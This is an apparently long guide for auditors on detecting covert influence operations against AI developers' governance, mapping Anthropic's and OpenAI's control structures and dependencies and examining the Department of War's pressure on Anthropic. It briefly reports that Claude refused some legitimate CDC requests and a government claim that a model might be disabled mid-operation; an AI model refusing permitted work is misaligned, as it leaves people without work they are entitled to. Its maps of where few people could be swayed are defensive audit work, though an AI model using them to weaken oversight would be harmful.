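# Detecting and auditing outside influence operations against the governance of AI developers

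## What is being protected and what counts as an influence operation

The companies that train the most capable AI systems decide largely for themselves when a system is safe enough to release. The governance that restrains them consists of the board, any trust or foundation that controls the company, the safety committee, the published safety framework, internal audit, and the outside evaluators who test the models. Many outsiders want to influence how these companies are governed. An investor may want an earlier launch, a rival may want a later one, and a government may want a model with fewer restrictions. Most argue for what they want under their own names, but some may hide who they are or pay others to speak for them. Before looking for these tactics, an auditor has to know what they could damage and how they differ from ordinary argument.

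### What each body can stop or delay

The board of directors has the widest powers. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, and it can refuse to approve a launch, a budget or a merger. At some companies, a trust or non-profit foundation appoints some or all of the board's members. The trust or foundation seldom makes decisions about individual models, but it can replace the people who do. Voting rights differ between companies, so an auditor has to establish them for each one.

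A safety committee, composed of directors or senior staff, reviews test results and can hold a release until someone fixes a fault. It usually judges the results against the company's safety framework, a document that sets out the company's advance commitments to certain tests and safeguards. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) discusses one kind of framework, the responsible scaling policy, which specifies when continuing to train or deploy models would be too dangerous without better protection. A framework can therefore delay a model both in training and at release. The company can amend its framework, so an outsider who cannot win an exception for one model may try to get the rule weakened for all of them.

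Internal audit cannot stop a launch by itself, but it can influence the decision through what it reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes it as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work, and that reports directly to the board. If a required test never took place, the board can stop the launch, but it may never learn about the missed test unless the auditors report it. Schuett warns that senior management can capture the function, which would also keep such findings from the board.

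Outside evaluators are in a similar position. Anderljung and colleagues want their findings to inform whether a company trains a model, how it deploys it and whether it recalls it, but the evaluators would not make those decisions themselves. Their independence also depends on who selects and pays them, who sets their questions and methods, who grants access to the model, and who decides what happens to the results. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access can in practice veto the scrutiny. An outside actor with influence over any of these arrangements could weaken an evaluation without approaching a director.

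In September 2026 Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that puts several of these functions into four layers, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists them: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them. The accord is not legally binding. It creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so much depends on whom each company hires and what it asks them to examine.

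### Three questions that separate an operation from open pressure

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change decisions or opinions in which the people behind it hide or falsify the sponsor, the identities or the purpose. Open pressure is bargaining, lobbying, litigation, criticism or a government demand that an actor makes under its own name. Three questions help to tell them apart:

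1. Does the sponsor hide its role?
2. Does anyone falsify facts or identities?
3. Does anyone coerce a decision-maker, or reward one improperly?

Governments apply much the same test to foreign states. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Defining foreign interference* covers conduct that is "hidden, dishonest, threatening or corrupting", and says Australia does not object to influence that is open and transparent. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, likewise treats foreign influence and lobbying as legitimate unless they involve covert or deceptive activity. These definitions concern foreign powers and national interests, but a domestic competitor could just as well be the hidden sponsor of a campaign against a laboratory's safety committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign influence and democratic governance* argues that an actor's methods are a better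 benchmark of malign influence than its identity, which is a reason to apply the same test to domestic actors.

The Council cites one definition under which interference must be both covert and coercive. That is too narrow for a laboratory, because it excludes a network of fake accounts that threatens nobody. The Australian wording is too broad, because it covers both open threats and secret campaigns. An auditor does better to separate the two. An organised effort is an influence operation if it hides its sponsor, uses a false identity or disguises its purpose. Coercion in the actor's own name is open pressure, though it may be unlawful and may do more damage than a covert campaign. Similarly, if a named company publishes a false statistic about a laboratory, it has lied openly, and the laboratory needs to answer the lie but doesn't need to look for a concealed actor.

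### Four invented cases

| Case | Hidden sponsor? | False facts or identities? | Coercion or improper reward? | Provisional answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named investor demands a board seat as the price of new capital | No | No | No | Open pressure |
| A union organises a petition against a model's release | No | No | No | Open pressure |
| A critic of the safety committee does not disclose her funder | Unclear | No sign | No sign | Undecided |
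| Forty accounts pose as customers and demand shorter safety tests | Yes | Yes | No | Influence operation |

The investor is bargaining, and hard bargaining isn't necessarily improper. Privately threatening to ruin one director's career unless she voted for him would change the third answer but not the first two. If he turned out to be holding the shares for someone who wanted to stay hidden, the first answer would change as well.

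The petition can look far more suspicious than it is, since thousands of people may send the same sentence within an hour at the union's request. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, the researcher Shannon McGregor calls enlisting supporters for coordinated posting "a routine campaign practice". Facebook says in the same article that content is not a reliable signal of an operation, because deceptive campaigns reuse real posts and real people unwittingly share material that operators made. Identical wording is therefore weak evidence that the union is running an influence operation, while invented signatories would be strong evidence.

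A critic who hasn't disclosed her funder is harder to classify. She may have said nothing because nobody asked, because the donor wanted privacy, or because the grant came years before she took any interest in the company. An auditor would want to know whether anyone actively concealed the money, such as by routing it through an intermediary or denying it existed, and whether the funder influenced what she wrote. Even if so, her arguments would still have to be judged on their merits.

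If she had been an organisation, the worry would be that she was a front group, one that claims to be independent but is funded or directed by a hidden sponsor. One recent example, from outside AI governance, is a Russian-origin operation that ran a false think-tank aimed at Latin America, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the think-tank had local employees who interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked research institute that listed real experts who had never agreed to appear. Honest staff and a list of respected experts are therefore not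 enough to establish who controls a group.

The fake customers are a case of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while misrepresenting who runs them. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the company's policy for its platforms, is somewhat narrower because it requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the policy regardless of content or ideology. An earlier version also required that a network primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Dropping that requirement makes the policy more relevant here, because the people running forty fake customers might only want to alarm one committee.

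### The three channels and the chain

Outside actors can reach a laboratory's governance through economic pressure, media campaigns and covert support. Economic pressure targets things the company needs, such as capital, customers, computing power and permission to sell. It is usually open, though the stated reason for it may be false. Media campaigns target what directors, staff and the public believe, and they become influence operations when they use false identities. Covert support is secret funding for groups or people who influence how the company is overseen, such as advocacy groups, experts or advisers. Transparency International's *How OGP Members Can Counter Covert Foreign Political Finance* describes the political version, in which money reaches parties, campaigns or well-connected elites through structures that obscure a tie to a foreign state.

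An influence operation does harm only if four steps all happen: an actor uses a channel, the channel reaches a person or body, that person or body changes a decision, and the change weakens oversight. An auditor needs evidence for each step, because any one can fail even when the others appear to have happened.

Suppose that the forty false customers complain in March that safety testing makes the product late, and that in April the safety committee cuts the test period from six weeks to two. The sequence is suggestive. Still, the auditor has to find out:

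- **Actor:** who runs the accounts.
- **Channel:** whether the same people really control all forty.
- **Person or body reached:** whether any committee member saw the posts, or a briefing that drew on them.
- **Decision changed:** whether the complaints moved the committee. A draft from February that already proposed two weeks would count heavily against it.
- **Oversight weakened:** whether two weeks catches less than six did. If engineers had meanwhile automated the slowest tests, oversight may have lost nothing.

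Evidence of an influence operation can justify action even if it doesn't show that the operation affected a decision. Forty false accounts are worth reporting to the platform whether or not anyone on the committee read their posts, but they do not show that the committee was weak or that its decision was bad.

The operators' own claims are poor evidence for the later links, because people who sell influence have clients to impress. OpenAI rated the Latin American operation at five, the second-highest level on an impact scale, with evidence that it had prompted public comment from politicians in several countries. But CNA reports that the operators also asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for despite having played no part in them.

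### How thin the public record is

Very few covert operations aimed directly at a laboratory's board, safety committee or auditors have become public. The closest documented activity appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes campaigns against the company's reputation and against American data centres. The campaigns drew little observable engagement, and there was no sign that anyone targeted OpenAI's internal oversight.

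Research on the subject therefore relies on indirect evidence. Cases of open pressure on AI companies show which decisions can be influenced and how, but not how an operation might be concealed. Campaigns against reputation or infrastructure show how operators disguise themselves, but they usually don't come close to affecting a governance decision. Cases from other industries show possible motives and methods. According to OpenAI, a pro-Chinese network of inauthentic accounts denigrated the mining company Lynas in 2022 over a rare-earths plant it planned in Texas, and outside investigators judged that the aim was to harm companies competing with China's dominance of the market. An AI laboratory's commercial rivals, or a state acting for them, could have a similar reason to target it, but the Lynas case doesn't show whether any have tried to do so through a laboratory's safety committee.

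The lack of reported cases may mean that such operations are rare, or that they go undetected or undisclosed. Social media platforms can observe accounts but not boardrooms, and a company that found a compromised adviser would have reasons to deal with it quietly. Nobody can yet say which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Two ways of being wrong

Attribution is a judgement, with stated confidence, about who is behind an activity, and is a separate task from showing that an operation exists. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) note that people can assign blame with or without evidence, and they reserve the term "attribution" for a methodical process of collecting and assessing evidence. They separate technical, behavioural and contextual evidence, and add a legal and ethical assessment of whether assigning blame is proportionate. Much public attribution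 falls short of this. Of 59 published reports they reviewed, 19 made an attribution and 26 cited someone else's, so several reports naming the same sponsor may rest on a single judgement.

The reliability of a warning sign also depends on the base rate, which is the share of suspicious cases that are real operations. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 200 suspicious cases are real, and that a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of the real cases and 20 per cent of the innocent ones. It will flag 8 real operations and 38 innocent cases, so a flagged case has about a 17 per cent chance of being real. If 100 of the 200 were real, that chance would be 80 per cent. The true base rate for operations against a laboratory's oversight is unknown, which is a reason to distrust any single indicator, however striking.

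If a real operation goes undetected, a hidden sponsor keeps influencing what the company releases, while the directors still believe they decided freely. A rule relaxed for one model also stays relaxed for the next.

A false accusation can weaken the oversight that the audit is supposed to protect by driving away legitimate critics. Anderljung and colleagues count users and civil society among those who can push a developer towards more responsible conduct, and critics outside the company may notice what its own staff have reasons to overlook. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe sees the same danger in overly broad laws against foreign interference, which can chill civil society or serve political ends.

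Suspicion can do harm even without a formal accusation. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk, and that they called the demands overly broad and intimidating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the company was looking for possible conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that serving a subpoena through a sheriff was standard procedure. Whether a competitor secretly backs a critic is a fair question, and the first of the three, but OpenAI's pursuit of it was hard on at least one small group. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi, who is hostile to OpenAI's conduct in the affair, quotes a member of a group with three full-time staff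 calling it the most stressful period of their professional life.

Real operations can also cast suspicion on people who have nothing to do with them. When OpenAI announced that Chinese-origin accounts had been stirring up opposition to data centres, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the finding echoed recent rhetoric from others in the industry. OpenAI called the debate legitimate and found that the operators were exploiting concerns the public already had. A resident's worry about her electricity bill is still genuine if a fake account abroad repeats it, but a company that wants to build a data centre nearby has an obvious interest in conflating her with the operation.

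## Mapping who can change the company's oversight and whom they depend on

An exposure map is a table of the company's oversight decisions, the people who can make or change each one, and the outsiders those people or the company depend on. Drawing it up before looking for any operation guards against building the investigation around one suspect. For example, if a cloud supplier's allies attack a laboratory's safety committee in the press, an auditor who starts with that event tends to look for ways the supplier could influence the committee, and may miss that a lender could do so with one phone call.

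### Building the map

Four decisions belong in every map: removing a director, amending the safety framework, ending an outside evaluator's access, and waiving a condition for release. For each one, the auditor records:

1. the document that grants the power, such as the charter, a committee's terms of reference or the evaluator's contract
2. the vote or signature it requires, including the quorum and who breaks a tie
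3. who can appoint or dismiss the people who cast that vote
4. what happens if nobody acts
5. the investors, suppliers, customers, governments and lenders on whom those people or the company rely

The fourth entry is easy to overlook. An evaluator's access may end because a contract expires in June and nobody renews it. An outsider who wants that result only has to delay the renewal, and there will be no vote for the auditor to examine.

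The auditor also has to compare the written rules with what people do. For example, a framework may require two signatures for a waiver, but in the last three cases one executive approved it by email and the second signed a week later. The map should then name the first executive, since anyone who wanted a waiver would only have to persuade that person.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because going public forced it to disclose a good deal about who controls it. The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump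 in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the money raised at a record $81.3 billion. The main division of control did not change between the October filing and the listing. It rests on five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
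| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' as if they were shares of the same vote. The founders decide general matters, on which the trust has no vote, but they can't choose the trust's directors, who make up most of the board. Together, the trust and the founders elect the whole board. Investors who held preferred shares chose one director before the listing and now choose none.

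Each continuing founder has one vote within Founder LLC (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so four of the seven can direct the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). An outsider who couldn't win over four founders might therefore still gain by preventing a majority, because the decision would then pass to the Class A shareholders. With seven founders, a deadlock on a yes-or-no question needs at least one abstention, but if one founder left, the other six could split three to three. The founders would still have a large block of votes in a deadlock, since they own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting some options.

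The number of people an outsider would have to persuade also falls as founders leave. Three can direct the share when five remain, and two can when three remain. Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Someone who bought up Class A shares would have to wait through several elections to replace even the directors whom those shares elect.

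Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run the company once enough founders have gone. That is probably right, but it depends on the rules for removing directors. Delaware law lets shareholders remove members of a staggered board like this one only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. An auditor should check whether the trust would keep its power to remove directors at will, and whether the charter sets a transition period after the founders' share ends.

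### Who could overrule the trust

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it has no authority over strategy or daily management. To remove him, it would have to elect directors willing to do so. Anyone who wanted to stop that could try to remove the trust, outvote it or leave it unable to act.

Public shareholders cannot remove it by themselves. Even voting together, they would fall short of the founders' 50.1 per cent, and they have no vote on the trust's directors. The strategic partners have even less power, although a Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

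The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. If he is right, the employees' Class E vote may be the trust's last protection against the founders. An auditor therefore needs the exact list of matters on which employees vote, the majority required, and how the company collects and counts their votes. A campaign among staff to weaken the trust would deserve more attention at Anthropic than at a company whose employees had no vote.

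In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation from before the listing. That certificate required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several share classes, to convert the trust's shares. From this, loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The auditor should obtain that agreement and check whether the investors' power lapsed when the company went public. There is also a voting agreement, which loops thinks might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

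The trust can be weakened without being removed. In early October one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three who were not. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so delaying one appointment was enough to give management the casting vote on most questions. Nothing suggests that an outsider caused the delay. The previous director had resigned in May, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest.

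Lichtenberg names four trustees, with a fifth place empty: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If a simple majority of sitting trustees is enough, three people can choose most of the board.

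According to Anthropic, its trustees hold no equity and don't share in its profits, so they wouldn't personally lose money if the share price fell. They may still depend on outsiders in other ways. A trustee who runs a charity or think-tank needs funding for it, so the map should list that organization's main funders. Listing them implies nothing about the trustee, but it makes a later change in funding easier to notice.

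The trustees also depend on others for information. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees will need technical advice, and the map should include whoever supplies it. Under the certificate in force in October, the company had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. An auditor can check whether those notices arrived and whether they left the trustees enough time to object.

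Every entry needs a date because these powers change. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reported that the trust could then elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise to three, based on time and how much money Anthropic raised. An auditor who relied on that description today would understate the trust's power and miss the founders' share.

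### How OpenAI differs

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has much of the power that Anthropic divides between its trust and founders. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation appoints the directors of the company that runs the business, and can remove them. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. Anthropic's trust has no comparable veto and can influence a release only through the directors it elects to the company's board. That board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

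The members of OpenAI's committee are especially important to map because the committee has a veto. An outsider who wanted an unsafe model released would not need to change the board if they could persuade the committee not to use that veto. The auditor should also check who sits on both the Foundation's board and the company's board. The two overlapped heavily when the arrangement began, and an outsider who influences a shared director gains influence on both boards.

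Regulators also belong on OpenAI's map because two attorneys general could change the company's oversight by consenting to modify the 2025 agreement. One commentator told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so, should its structure make a stock-market listing difficult. That is only a prediction, but in that case investors might also have a reason to seek the change.

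### Whom the company depends on

The map should also include people and organizations without a formal vote, because a company may give way to them. Anthropic depends most on computing power. According to The Tech Portal, its amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $16.96 billion, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in that much.

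Less than 8 per cent of Anthropic's commitments, $69.8 billion, falls due within 12 months. The company had almost twice that in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing raised more. Investors would therefore have limited leverage for now if they threatened to withhold new capital. A supplier could do more harm by delaying chips or data-centre capacity, since Anthropic cannot quickly buy the same amount elsewhere. Investors could regain power in later years if revenue failed to keep up with the commitments.

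Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Its stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), which reconstructed the company's finances before the prospectus was public, puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud business at over $100 billion. Augment, which published the article, adds that Amazon agreed to invest up to $33 billion in total, with some instalments tied to milestones. An auditor would want to know what the milestones were, who judged whether Anthropic had met them, and whether any remain. If one required releasing a model by a certain date, delaying the release for safety would cost Anthropic money, and an auditor could not learn this from share votes.

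The dependence on SpaceXAI is smaller but more awkward, because Elon Musk's company makes the competing Grok models. Smalera cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing power. A competitor could therefore withhold computing power from Anthropic, though it also has a reason to keep such a large customer, and the contract isn't evidence that SpaceXAI has used it to influence Anthropic's oversight. SpaceX's filing revealed the contract before Anthropic had published a filing of its own, so an auditor should read the other party's filings as well as those of the company under review.

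Other suppliers have become shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of stock in a private placement alongside the listing. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI. The map should also include lenders. Smalera mentions a reported chip lease, worth about $36 billion, that was being syndicated among several lenders in June. The auditor should check such agreements for clauses that let a lender demand repayment if the company misses a revenue target or postpones a product.

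The usual measure of a company's dependence on its customers is concentration, the share of revenue that comes from the largest few. The map should also record how soon each customer can leave. For example, a hypothetical customer that provides 12 per cent of revenue and can cancel in 30 days has more bargaining power this year than one that provides 15 per cent under a three-year contract. Amazon and Google resell Claude through their own cloud services, so what looks like one large customer in the accounts may represent thousands of businesses. Governments can be regulators as well as customers, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates why the map should record both roles.

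Some rights appear in neither the charter nor the accounts. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' services. The partnerships have since changed and Anthropic has listed, but the report is still a good guide to what to ask for. A partner with no vote may still be entitled to hear about a decision before it is final, which is often the best time to influence it.

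### Putting the map together

For Anthropic, a first version of the map might look like this:

| Decision | Who can make it | Who chooses those people | Outsiders to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a trust-elected director | The trustees | The trustees | Trustees' employers, funders and advisers |
| Replace another director | The founders, through Class F | Nobody, while enough founders remain | Class A shareholders, in case of deadlock |
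| Amend the safety framework | The people the framework names | The board or management | Governments, investors, large customers |
| End an evaluator's access | Whoever signs the contract | Management | The evaluator's other clients and funders |
| Waive a release condition | The executive or committee with that authority | Management or the board | Customers awaiting the model, partners with milestones |

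The last three rows are still too vague to be useful. To replace each general description with a name, an auditor needs the internal rules on who may sign what, the evaluators' contracts and the minutes of recent release decisions.

### Ranking the exposures

It is better to rank exposures by how few people an outsider would have to influence, how long the change would last, and how likely anyone would be to notice. Ranking them by the amount of money involved would put the computing contracts first and the trustees last. The auditor can grade each of the three factors as low, medium or high, but multiplying the grades into a single score would suggest more precision than they have.

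On this basis, appointments to Anthropic's trust should rank high because a handful of people make them, their effects can outlast any one model, and outsiders see little of the process. The computing contracts also rank high because a supplier could strain the whole company, though a sudden refusal to deliver would be hard to hide. Disagreement among the founders ranks lower while all seven remain, but would rank higher if some left. An attempt to win a vote by buying Class A shares ranks near the bottom.

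A person whose vote ranks low does not necessarily rank low themselves. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day the company listed that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". An auditor can hold the company to that promise, but it is not a reason to lower an exposure's rank.

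### Recording what normal contact looks like

After ranking the exposures, the auditor needs to know how the people on the map usually deal with outsiders, since directors routinely talk to investors and engineers to suppliers. For the highest-ranked exposures, the auditor should record the date of each official contact, who asked for it, who took part and what it was about. The record should leave out private messages and critics who have never approached a decision-maker, because including them would turn a map of the company's weak points into a file on its opponents.

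The baseline should cover at least a year, so that contract renewals and annual meetings don't look suspicious. For Anthropic, it shouldn't rely on the autumn of 2026 alone, because a company preparing to list talks to bankers, lawyers and large investors far more than usual. Such contact will increase again when the share lock-ups end. Most existing holders can't sell freely for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders and holders of more than 0.5 per cent can't for up to 365 days. The map should include those dates, along with trustee elections and the expiry of major contracts.

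Even a good baseline produces false alarms. Suppose a company tracks ten decision-makers, and each hears from one supplier twice a month on average. If the contacts come at random, any one person will have a burst of five or more contacts in about 5 per cent of months. Over a year there are 120 monthly counts, so the auditor should expect about six bursts even if the supplier wants nothing unusual.

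A burst of contact deserves a closer look when something else changes with it. Suppose a supplier's account manager has always spoken to the infrastructure team about delivery dates, and then one of the supplier's executives calls a member of the safety committee twice in the week before a release decision. The person, the subject and the timing are all new. The supplier may have a good explanation, such as a chip fault that affects the safety tests, and the auditor should ask for it before drawing any conclusion.

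## Testing economic pressure from investors, customers and governments

Once the exposure map shows who could pressure an AI company, the auditor has to find out whether any of them has done so, what they wanted, and whether they gave their real reason. Even open pressure needs testing, because the person making the demand may be acting for someone else.

### The procedure

The auditor starts by collecting contracts, term sheets (summaries of the terms an investor proposes), side letters (private agreements that accompany a main contract), loan agreements and written threats. People often make threats by telephone, so the auditor should also ask the decision-makers on the map whether they have received any threats and whether they took notes.

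Few of these documents will mention safety, but a condition in them can still affect oversight if it sets a release date, removes a restriction on how customers use a model, or lets an investor withdraw money unless the company changes its structure. For each such condition, the auditor records what the company would lose by refusing and when.

The auditor then compares those dates with the decision record (the dated drafts, minutes, votes and messages that show how the company reached a governance decision). Suppose an investor signs a side letter on 3 March promising $2 billion if a model ships by 30 June, and on 20 May the safety committee cuts the model's testing from six weeks to three. The auditor can check a second model that the company was testing at the same time and that no side letter covered. If the committee halved that model's testing too, the money probably doesn't explain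 the cut. If it cut only the first model's testing, the auditor should ask the members what they knew about the side letter.

The pretext test compares the reason an actor gives for its pressure with what the actor does. The auditor asks:

1. Did the actor behave as though the reason were true, both before and after making the demand?
2. When did the actor first give this reason, and has it changed since?
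3. Does the demand go further than the reason would justify?
4. Did the actor make the same demand of others in the same position?
5. What would the actor have done if it had only an ordinary commercial or policy motive?

The fifth question matters because people in business often give false reasons for their demands. A customer that only wants a discount may claim that a delay will ruin it. If an ordinary motive would have led to the same demand at the same time, a false reason is very weak evidence of a hidden sponsor.

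### The Department of War's demand

The best-documented case of economic pressure on an AI developer involves the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The department wanted Anthropic to lift its last restrictions on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to exclude the company from federal work. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit made emails, memos and sworn statements public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

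US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic that it must accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could go onto GenAI.mil, a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other AI suppliers as well as Anthropic.

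Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

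The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. Hegseth then ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with it. The formal designation came on 3 March. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

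On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures. As Semafor reported, the department could still find other suppliers and didn't have to use Claude.

### The government's case

Hegseth mainly argued that the armed forces must be able to use a model for any lawful purpose, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

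Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the security reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and became increasingly hostile in the press. He also wrote that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

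Some of this was based on real incidents. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive also asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei told the department before the February orders that the company had no objection. Government lawyers also said that Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

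The government denied that it was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Its lawyers pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the department acted only after the company refused the contract term. They said the department would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish criticism. They also asked Lin to defer to the department's predictions about national security and to treat any procedural errors as harmless.

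The argument from timing has some force but is incomplete. Anthropic's two restrictions were also years old, and the department had tolerated them. By late February Anthropic had both rejected the new clause and taken the dispute to the public, so the dates alone can't show which of these provoked the government.

### How the judge tested the reason

Lin looked first at how the department had treated Anthropic while the same two restrictions were in force. The department had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. She found no record of anyone in the department identifying a supply chain risk before March 2026. The designation was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, made three days before he called Anthropic a danger, because using the Act would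 have treated the company as essential to national security.

The department's later behaviour also did not fit the stated reason. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here", although two days earlier he had described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin concluded that none of this was consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

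The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, a danger that signing a contract would not have removed. That argument rules out an otherwise plausible explanation of the email, that the government considered Anthropic dangerous on the current terms but safe on better ones. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence of pretext, because even a department that truly distrusted Claude would have needed time to replace it.

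The order of events also counted against the government. Hegseth announced the outcome on a Friday, Michael's memo justifying it was dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. The law also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Lin found statements saying they were not, but no sign that anyone had considered an alternative.

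The government's stated reason changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. In a declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer the government's lawyers were warning about "model poisoning" and said that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the only remaining reason to treat the company differently was that the government had lost trust in it.

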